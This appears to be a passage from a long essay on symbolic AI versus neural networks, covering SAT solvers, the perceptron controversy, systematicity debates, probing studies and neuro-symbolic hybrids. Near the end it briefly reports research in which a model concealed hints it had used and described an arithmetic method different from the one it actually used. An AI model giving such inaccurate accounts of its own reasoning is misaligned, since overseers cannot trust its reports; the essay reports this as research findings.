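together with the rules that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The axiom is true in Boolean algebra. The Robbins conjecture was that the converse also holds, so that these axioms are enough to derive everything else in Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students worked on the problem without solving it. In October 1996 a program called EQP, which William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof after searching for eight days. EQP derived new equations from old ones and discarded those that grew too long. The proof was short enough for people to check.

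Programs also became much better at satisfiability, the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions. Suppose the conditions are "*p* or *q*", "not *p* or *r*" and "not *r*". The last condition makes *r* false, so *p* must be false, and therefore *q* must be true. Here each step forces the next, but usually a program has to guess some values and go back when a guess leads to a contradiction. Three hundred variables have more combinations of values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

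Zhang traces the basic method to work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and others in the early 1960s. It improved greatly in 1996, when João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah wrote a solver that could use the contradictions it reached. The solver identified which guesses had caused each contradiction and added a condition that ruled out that combination for the rest of the search. Within about a decade, solvers could handle some industrial problems with a million variables, although nobody has found a method that is fast on every problem.

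In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to find out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took 800 processors about two days and filled 200 terabytes.

Planning programs descended from the General Problem Solver also had practical uses. Russell and Norvig report that American forces used one to organise transport for the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, involving up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. DARPA said that this application alone had more than repaid its thirty years of investment in AI.

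In May 1999 a symbolic program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's probe Deep Space 1. Engineers sent it goals such as photographing asteroids, and it scheduled and carried out the actions needed. It also diagnosed simulated faults. A timing error in the program stopped the first run, but a second run a few days later achieved the remaining aims. From 2004 to 2017 another planner chose observations for the satellite Earth Observing-1, for example by scheduling a second look at an erupting volcano.

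NASA researchers had earlier found the same kind of timing error in a different part of Remote Agent with a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of events in a design for one that breaks a stated requirement. Chip makers had a strong reason to adopt such methods after 1994, when a faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million. Other researchers proved whole programs correct. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the central part of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. People wrote the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long, and a program checked it.

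These proofs make a practical difference. Researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to eleven compilers, which translate programs into machine code, and reported more than 325 errors. After six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the parts of one compiler, CompCert, that had a machine-checked proof.

### What these successes support

These results contradict the claim that symbolic AI as a whole stagnated. Learning from contradictions was a general idea that worked on problems its inventors had never seen, which is what Lakatos asked of a progressive change. Its success also undermines Lighthill's argument that the combinatorial explosion cancels out the benefit of better computers.

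The case for GOFAI is weaker. Its best argument is that a single solver can check a circuit, colour numbers and draw up a timetable, which is the generality the General Problem Solver was supposed to have. In 1992 Henry Kautz, who had invented the story of the stolen car, and Bart Selman turned planning problems into satisfiability problems too. But in each case somebody first had to decide which facts mattered and express them as conditions, so the solver never had to work out whether something like the size of a box was relevant. Robbins had supplied the axioms, and NASA's engineers had described the spacecraft.

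These programs are also weak evidence about how people think. Nobody has suggested that an engineer who spots a faulty circuit unconsciously tests millions of combinations of values. The successes therefore support symbolic AI but do little to support or undermine GOFAI's two claims about human intelligence. They do give some support to Newell and Simon's claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence, since it proved sufficient for several tasks on which it had once seemed hopeless.

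### The perceptron controversy

The history of the perceptron suggests that researchers didn't choose between symbols and neural networks purely on the evidence, so their choices may not be a useful guide to which programme was progressive.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert analysed networks with one layer of adjustable connections. The simplest example of what such a network can't do has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and an output unit that should fire only when they differ. If the connections have strengths *a* and *b*, the unit fires when *ax* + *by* reaches the threshold *t*. It has to meet four requirements:

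- It stays silent when both inputs are 0, so 0 < *t*.
- It fires when only *x* is 1, so *a* ≥ *t*.
- It fires when only *y* is 1, so *b* ≥ *t*.
- It stays silent when both inputs are 1, so *a* + *b* < *t*.

The second and third requirements make *a* + *b* at least 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the last requirement. The network therefore cannot learn this task with any amount of training.

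Minsky and Papert proved much harder results about perceptrons whose association units each take input from part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs some units that take input from more and more points as the image gets larger. Yet a small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares.

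An extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty in the two-input case. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a strength of −2. If *a*, *b* and *t* are all 1, the output unit receives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when they differ, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The unsolved problem was how a network could learn such an arrangement by itself, because the training examples give the right answer for the output but not for the hidden unit.

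Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", though they called the question an important research problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that Minsky and Papert's mathematical analysis left out the multilayer machines Rosenblatt had discussed in his own chapters. Few people took up the question, and most AI researchers concluded that neural networks had no future, which went far beyond what the theorems had established.

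Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the affair as Snow White. Symbolic AI was the jealous sister, Lord DARPA had the money, and he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill neural networks. He admitted that there had been "some hostility" in their research and that they had thought work on networks wasted money and effort. But he said that more than half of their book consisted of findings in favour of perceptrons, and that they had wanted to learn which tasks suit which machines. He blamed the misreading on a culture that wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence, and so expected a verdict for or against each candidate. Papert was defending himself nearly twenty years after the book, but he had little reason to invent the hostility.

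Drawing on interviews with people involved in the field, Olazaran (1991) argues in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that researchers closed the controversy over neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened it in the late 1980s. In his view, the technical superiority of symbolic AI can't explain the closure, because the two sides were arguing about that very superiority. The same theorem could mean that networks were hopeless or that they needed another layer. Once the first reading had prevailed, it attracted students and money, and its opponents found it increasingly hard to make their case. In a 1996 article, Olazaran added that the success of symbolic AI did much to establish the standard story that neural networks had been refuted, and that this story helped to justify that success.

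This account fits 1969 well, since the evidence left the main question open. But Olazaran starts from the principle that superiority always results from closing a controversy and never causes the closure, and his history doesn't establish that. The theorem about two inputs is true whoever wins the controversy. When multilayer networks later learned the same task, they showed that at least some hidden units could be trained, and nobody could dismiss that as rhetoric.

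Researchers in 1969 also had reasonable grounds for betting on symbols, though not for treating networks as refuted. On the computers of the 1960s, getting a network to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones took an enormous amount of calculation, while simple symbolic programs were proving theorems. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had predicted in 1963 that heuristic programs would advance remarkably in the next ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks over the same period, because they had at most a few thousand units and nobody knew how to connect more, but he still considered them important in the long run.

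### Why the field changed its mind

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could learn useful hidden units by backpropagation. The method calculates the error at the output, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed, and slightly adjusts each connection's strength to reduce the error. Zhang notes that Paul Werbos had described how to train an extra layer this way in his 1974 dissertation, which attracted little attention. If the field had responded only to evidence, the dissertation might have reopened the question twelve years earlier.

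The early demonstrations were modest. Papert pointed out that one network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn whether two inputs differed. People who already believed in networks could be impressed that it learned this at all, but others could note how slowly it learned. Circumstances helped the believers, because interest in expert systems was fading, DARPA resumed its support for neural networks after a study in 1987 and 1988, and computers had become cheap enough for people to try the methods themselves. Simon, who had doubts about networks, told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that connectionists owed "a great deal of their popularity" to the ease of passing programs from one computer to another.

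He accepted that the symbolic theory of mind had spread in a similar way. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was an obvious place to adopt the theory in the 1960s, but about 56 of every 83 hours of computer use there went to debugging and maintenance, and the centre was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the idea that the mind is a computer only once they had personal computers in their laboratories. If so, familiarity with a machine helped both traditions, and the popularity of either is weak evidence that it was right.

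Hardware suited to networks arrived later. Backpropagation through many layers needs a great deal of computing power, and this limited researchers until they began to run networks on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Shannon was right that networks would take longer. One reason he gave was the limited size of the networks that people could simulate, which had nothing to do with whether symbols are the basis of intelligence.

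Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières traced the shift through citations in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). They searched the Web of Science, an index of research publications, for terms typical of each tradition, such as "expert system" and "theorem prover" for symbolic AI and "perceptron" and "deep learning" for connectionism. They found about 65,000 symbolic publications and 106,000 connectionist ones, then compared how many works from each period the two groups cited, adjusting for the growth of science as a whole. Connectionist work had more influence in the early years, symbolic work overtook it during the 1960s, and connectionist work moved ahead again in the 1990s.

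The study is good evidence of when attention moved, but not of why, and its result depends partly on the search terms. The shift began well before neural networks had their biggest successes, so those successes can't have started it.

Symbolic AI had benefited from the premature verdict against neural networks in 1969. For about fifteen years it had little competition for students, journals and grants, so some of its lead reflects how many talented people were working on it. Nobody knows what neural networks would have achieved with a larger share, though on the computers of the 1970s it might not have been much. The researchers who left symbolic AI around 1990 may also have judged too early. They had better reasons than those who had given up on neural networks, since GOFAI had failed for some twenty years to reproduce common sense, but much of what they left behind soon started working.

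## What neural networks show about the symbolic picture

In 1988, Jerry Fodor, who had proposed Mentalese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument that neural networks could not explain human thought at all. The researchers who moved to networks around 1990 did so despite this argument, which is probably the best anyone has given for the symbolic picture of the mind. The argument is about human thought, so a network doesn't refute it just by performing well.

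### John, Mary and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, imagined someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that, since anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. It applies to grammar but not to vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

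Thought seems to be systematic too, and from this they argued for symbols:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the thought has parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, the explanation is easy, because whoever has the parts can put them together the other way round.
4. If the two thoughts have no parts in common, being able to think one gives no reason to expect the other.
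5. Nobody has offered a different explanation.
6. Thoughts therefore have parts, as sentences do, and people think in something like Mentalese.
7. The states of a neural network don't have such parts, unless the network is running a symbolic system.
8. The mind is therefore not a neural network, except in the sense that a network may be the hardware on which the symbols run.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that an engineer could build a Turing machine out of a neural network, and they never said that a network couldn't behave systematically.

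They also considered an obvious repair to the networks, representing a thought as a set of features such as "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object". This fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has exactly the same features. In both, John and Bill are subjects, Mary and Sally are objects, and the verbs are "loves" and "hates". Finer features, such as "John as lover of Mary", would remove the confusion, but a network would then need almost as many features as there are sentences.

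The third step is weaker than it looks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a Turing machine can have symbols for John, Mary and loving and still be unable to represent Mary's loving John. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that such a machine is possible, but reply that somebody would have to add a special restriction to get it, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. That reply is reasonable, but it lowers the standard that networks have to meet. If some way of training networks nearly always made them systematic, it would explain systematicity about as well as a default does. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), which sides with the critics of networks, similarly argues that one systematic network would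 prove nothing, but a learning method that reliably produced such networks would contradict the main criticism.

### Smolensky's arithmetic

The connectionist Paul Smolensky attacked the seventh step by showing how a network could combine parts without storing them separately. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave every part and every role its own pattern of activity. Suppose that John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To put a person into a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's. It then adds the results:

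John loves Mary: (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

Mary loves John: (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The same four units represent both thoughts, and none of them stands for John. Yet the network can compute who the lover is. It multiplies each half of the pattern by the numbers for the lover role, adds the results and divides by two. For the first thought this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the numbers for John. For the second it gives 3 and 1, the numbers for Mary. Longer patterns can represent whole sentences, including sentences inside other sentences.

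Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that when a symbolic system represents John's loving Mary, a symbol for John is physically present and so can have effects. In Smolensky's pattern, they argued, John is only something one could calculate. But the network's own connections can do that calculation, and the rest of the network then responds to who the lover is. A better objection is that nothing makes a network use this scheme. Smolensky showed that networks can have structured representations, but not that training will produce them.

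### New combinations of old words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether trained networks could carry out new combinations of familiar words. In 2018 they published SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice" and "walk left and run", each paired with the right series of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes three ways they divided the commands between training and testing. When they divided them at random, the networks were almost perfect. When the test commands needed longer series of actions than any in training, the networks did very badly. They also did badly when training included "jump" only by itself. Even after learning "walk twice" and "run twice", the best network got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces this failure to the network's pattern for the new verb, which was not similar to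 its patterns for the verbs it knew, so the network did not treat the new verb in the same way.

One solution was to have the network produce symbols. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes a system by Maxwell Nye and colleagues in which a network inferred a grammar from examples and wrote it down. The written grammar then translated every command correctly, including the long ones. This result strongly illustrates Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can manage without the grammar.

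Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a network on many related puzzles so that it would learn to combine words in general. It passed several of the SCAN tests but failed on longer outputs. In 2023 he and Baroni reported a better version in *Nature*. Each puzzle used a tiny artificial language with four words for coloured discs and three for rules. In one such language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the disc before this word three times". The network received some examples and a question, which could use a word that the examples showed only by itself. People who tried similar puzzles got about 80% right, and the network did about as well. Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

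The newest test of their method is *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, in which Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network and then varied the puzzles.

| Questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| New questions from Lake and Baroni's own benchmark | 95.2% |
| Eight words long, the longest in training | 64.5% |
| Nine words long | 16.3% |
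| Seven words, with a rule that swaps two parts, one of them a single word | 74–78% |
| The same, but both parts have several words | 36–51% |
| A rule that returns only one disc, which never occurs in training | 0% |

The high score on the benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems, because 178 of its 200 languages used a combination of rule types that the network had already met in training, and only one contained a new type. The network could also answer both halves of a two-step question separately but fail when they were combined. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it had learned to rearrange familiar patterns but had not learned rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar failures and add that even perfect scores wouldn't settle the matter. A mind that could think only four thoughts, *a* loves *a*, *a* loves *b*, *b* loves *a* and *b* loves *b*, might store them as a list. It would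 behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why nobody has a mind with only three of the four thoughts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise argues that the original claim was about representations and not just behaviour.

These networks were small and had trained only on puzzles. Large language models do better. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 examples of how to break up a SCAN command and solve it piece by piece. It then got at least 99% right, even on the long commands. When they only had it reason step by step, it got 16%. The researchers had supplied the idea of breaking up the command, but not the grammar or the answers. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also finds the evidence more encouraging for large models, and points out that people aren't perfectly systematic.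 In Lake and Baroni's puzzles, people fall back on rules of thumb, and networks trained on such puzzles reproduce people's mix of right and wrong answers better than a purely symbolic program does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people make mistakes because they run out of memory or attention, even though they know the rules. As evidence, they noted that people do better with more time, or with pencil and paper. Language models also do better when they can write out intermediate steps. If that improvement shows that people have mastered the rules, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be some evidence of the same in a network. The argument from systematicity is still a good reason to think that minds and capable networks have structured representations, but a much weaker reason to think the structure consists of symbols, since Smolensky's patterns have structure too.

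### Common sense without a list of facts

Dreyfus made a different objection to the symbolic picture, that nobody could write down what people understand simply by being people. Language models are evidence for his view. Their developers trained networks to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The networks learned much of common sense this way, without the developers writing down that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen or that children don't want two kites.

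The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind of understanding in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU. The test asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. At a competition in 2016 the best program got 58% of such questions right, when guessing would have got nearly half. By 2019 a network trained on text had reached 90%, while thirty years of work on Cyc had produced nothing comparable.

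The answers to a well-known test may be in a network's training data, so newer tests are designed to rule this out. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the aim and which objects matter, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by relevance. People could solve all of the games, but the best models at the time scored under 1%. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

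This progress also counts against what Dreyfus and his brother suggested in 1988, that a network might need the size and initial wiring of a human brain to generalise as people do. They thought it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a body that could get hurt in order to learn from its own experience. Four years later Dreyfus wrote that building a learning machine enough like us seemed at least as unlikely as capturing human understanding in a symbolic program. Language models have no bodies or bodily needs, and they run on ordinary digital hardware.

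His best example of the danger was a network that the American army supposedly trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work until somebody noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without were taken on a cloudy one. The network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may be a legend, since nobody has found a record of the experiment, but networks do make this kind of mistake. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals, so the networks could use the source of an image to predict the disease, and they usually did worse on images from elsewhere. Training on far larger and more varied data has made such mistakes less common, even though the networks still have no bodies.

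Dreyfus has a partial defence in his claim that when people choose the examples for a network, the intelligence really comes from those people. People with bodies and feelings wrote the text that language models learn from, and companies then train the models further on people's judgements about which answers are better. A human sense of what is appropriate can therefore get into a machine that has no needs of its own. Harry Collins's view that people learn mainly by immersion in other people's talk fits this rather well. But this defence saves only the idea that common sense comes from embodied people, not the Dreyfus brothers' suggestion that the machine itself might need a body.

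Others deny that any of these scores show understanding. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that to make a claim is to take part in a practice in which others can challenge it and hold the speaker to account. A language model's output enters that practice, but only the people who use it can be answerable for it. On this view better performance makes no difference, because the model lacks a position among people rather than an ability. Haugeland similarly requires that a thinker be able to take responsibility, and he may well be right about responsibility. But Dreyfus predicted that machines without our concerns would fail to generalise as we do. That was a prediction about performance, so an objection that holds for every possible score can't be used to judge whether he was correct.

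### What is inside the network

Dreyfus also thought networks showed that skill doesn't depend on a theory of the world. He said computers running them "do not count as physical symbol systems". Some later critics of language models went further and described them as little more than enormous tables of memorised text.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues against the view that these models work as lookup tables, and sets out conditions for a network to represent something. The network must have an internal state that carries information about the thing, and it must be able to use that information to behave reliably in relation to the thing. The state must also help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when somebody uses it to find their way, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

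The best-known test used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and turn over the discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Yetman reports that 99.99% of the moves it suggested were legal. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of all possible lines of play. In ordinary games, including the missing lines, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, even though a table of its training games would have had no entry for many of those positions.

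To test whether the network represented the board, Li's group then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the activity inside the first one. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when they applied it to an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also changed the activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. The network's suggested moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represents discs as "my discs" and "the other player's discs" rather than as black and white. Pengi, the program that played the penguin game, similarly represented blocks by their roles, but its programmers had chosen those roles.

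Dreyfus had proposed testing such findings by checking whether networks that start with different random connection strengths develop the same internal features when they learn the same task. If they did, they might have discovered the structure of the domain, as the rationalists he criticised would expect. His main evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, in which researchers had found no consistent features from one training run to the next. Newer evidence is mixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five language models that differed only in their random starting strengths, and found that between 1% and 5% of units had a counterpart in the others. That favours Dreyfus, though single units may be the wrong place to look. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven different kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar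 representations of the board. Networks converge most easily on a game with fixed rules, so this doesn't show that there is a theory of everyday life for them to learn.

Other experiments show that a learned model can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, only 67% of its routes were valid. In 2025 Vafa's group trained another network on the orbits of planets. It predicted positions accurately, but when they used it to calculate forces, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned the whole structure behind the data, so researchers need to probe each network separately.

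In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something closer to reasoning in one of the company's language models. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The program that identified Carl's grandparent also used an intermediate step, but a programmer had supplied its rule.

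So these networks do have representations, but they work differently from GOFAI's symbols. A token such as ANN is either in an expression or not, it has its own place in memory, and a GOFAI program applies its rules by comparing the shapes of such tokens. Patterns in a network can be more or less active, many of them share the same units, and the network processes them by multiplying and adding. Nobody chose the network's vocabulary. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had noticed some of this in 1988 in a small network of Geoffrey Hinton's that learned family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features such as nationality, but most matched nothing that people have a word for, and teaching the network one more fact could change what a unit responded to.

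Newell and Simon could still count the Texas pattern as a symbol, as Simon did with Pengi's representations, but their hypothesis would then rule out very little. It is more informative to say that Dreyfus was right about symbols but that neural networks still use representations.

### Proof checkers and programs

Many of the strongest AI systems now combine a neural network with symbolic software. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, is a clear example. A symbolic program deduced everything it could from a geometrical figure. If that wasn't enough for a proof, a language model suggested adding a point or a line, and the program tried again. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while the symbolic program alone solved 14. Endlessly many points could be added to a figure, and the network picked out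 ones that might be relevant, which symbolic AI had always relied on its programmers to do.

Lean is a more general tool. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks every step by explicit rules. Language models often make mistakes in long arguments, but when a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker immediately shows which step failed, and the model can try another. Developers also use the checker's results as a training signal. Dreyfus had seen in 1992 why this would work better in some subjects than in others. A machine that learns by trial and error needs a rule for measuring how well it is doing. He said that games supply one, and described a backgammon program that had become a good tournament player by playing against itself. Everyday life has no such rule, but Lean provides one for mathematics.

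In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a square of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger squares both have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant has a shortcut. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the square. Both proofs come with versions that Lean can check. Lean guarantees that each step follows, but people have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, just as someone had to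 decide what ON meant in the blocks world.

Language models also write ordinary programs. To count how many whole numbers up to a million contain a 7, a model can write a few lines of code, run them and read the output. That computation is as symbolic as any AI program from the 1950s, but a neural network chose the method and wrote the code for that one problem.

### Three ways to read the hybrids

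Gary Marcus takes such systems as a vindication of symbols. He had argued since the 1990s that networks are bad at learning rules that apply to any input. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers from even ones only, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still writes 0 at the end, because it never learned to copy the last digit. In 2025 he argued that models which get better results by running code had accidentally proved the case for hybrids. Many researchers shared his doubts about networks alone. In a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce general intelligence, and more than 60% thought human-level reasoning would need a large share of symbolic methods. The survey predates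 most of the results in this section's later examples, and its respondents were volunteers.

The evidence supports Marcus on reliability more than on intelligence. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system that relied on the proof checker Lean reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English and no proof checker. The checker is very useful, but the networks didn't need it to solve problems that nearly everyone finds hard. A hybrid in which a network decides what to prove, and how, is also very different from GOFAI, which held that thinking itself was symbol manipulation.

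Someone could therefore say that symbols are just tools for networks, as pencil and paper are for people. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) encourages this view. Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all built in their knowledge of the subject. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. This is a serious criticism of Cyc and expert systems. But Sutton's two general methods were learning and search, and search was Newell and Simon's own idea. Sutton also did not regard language models as a clean example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview he criticised them for learning from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

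The comparison with tools works for Lean and code, but less well for the long passages of reasoning that many models now write before they answer. These passages consist of discrete words, the model reads them back, and its answers are usually worse without them. A defender of GOFAI might see this as reckoning in Hobbes's sense. However, the model doesn't follow explicit rules to get from one sentence to the next, and the sentences don't always show what led to the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that one of the company's models mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it.

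Smolensky had described a third possibility in 1990. He expected to find symbolic structures embedded in a continuous system, much as physicists find discrete families of particles in theories built on continuous mathematics. A symbolic description would then be useful and roughly true, but the underlying processes would be more flexible than any set of rules. He didn't want networks merely to run symbolic programs, because he thought they would then be as brittle as the programs. The Othello board and the Texas pattern look like what he expected. The taxi map does too, since calling it a map explains most of the routes but fails when streets close.

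The Anthropic researchers who found the Texas pattern also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Newell and Simon used what people said while solving problems as evidence for the rules in their heads. The model's explanation would have fitted a symbolic program very well, even though the model computed the answer in another way.
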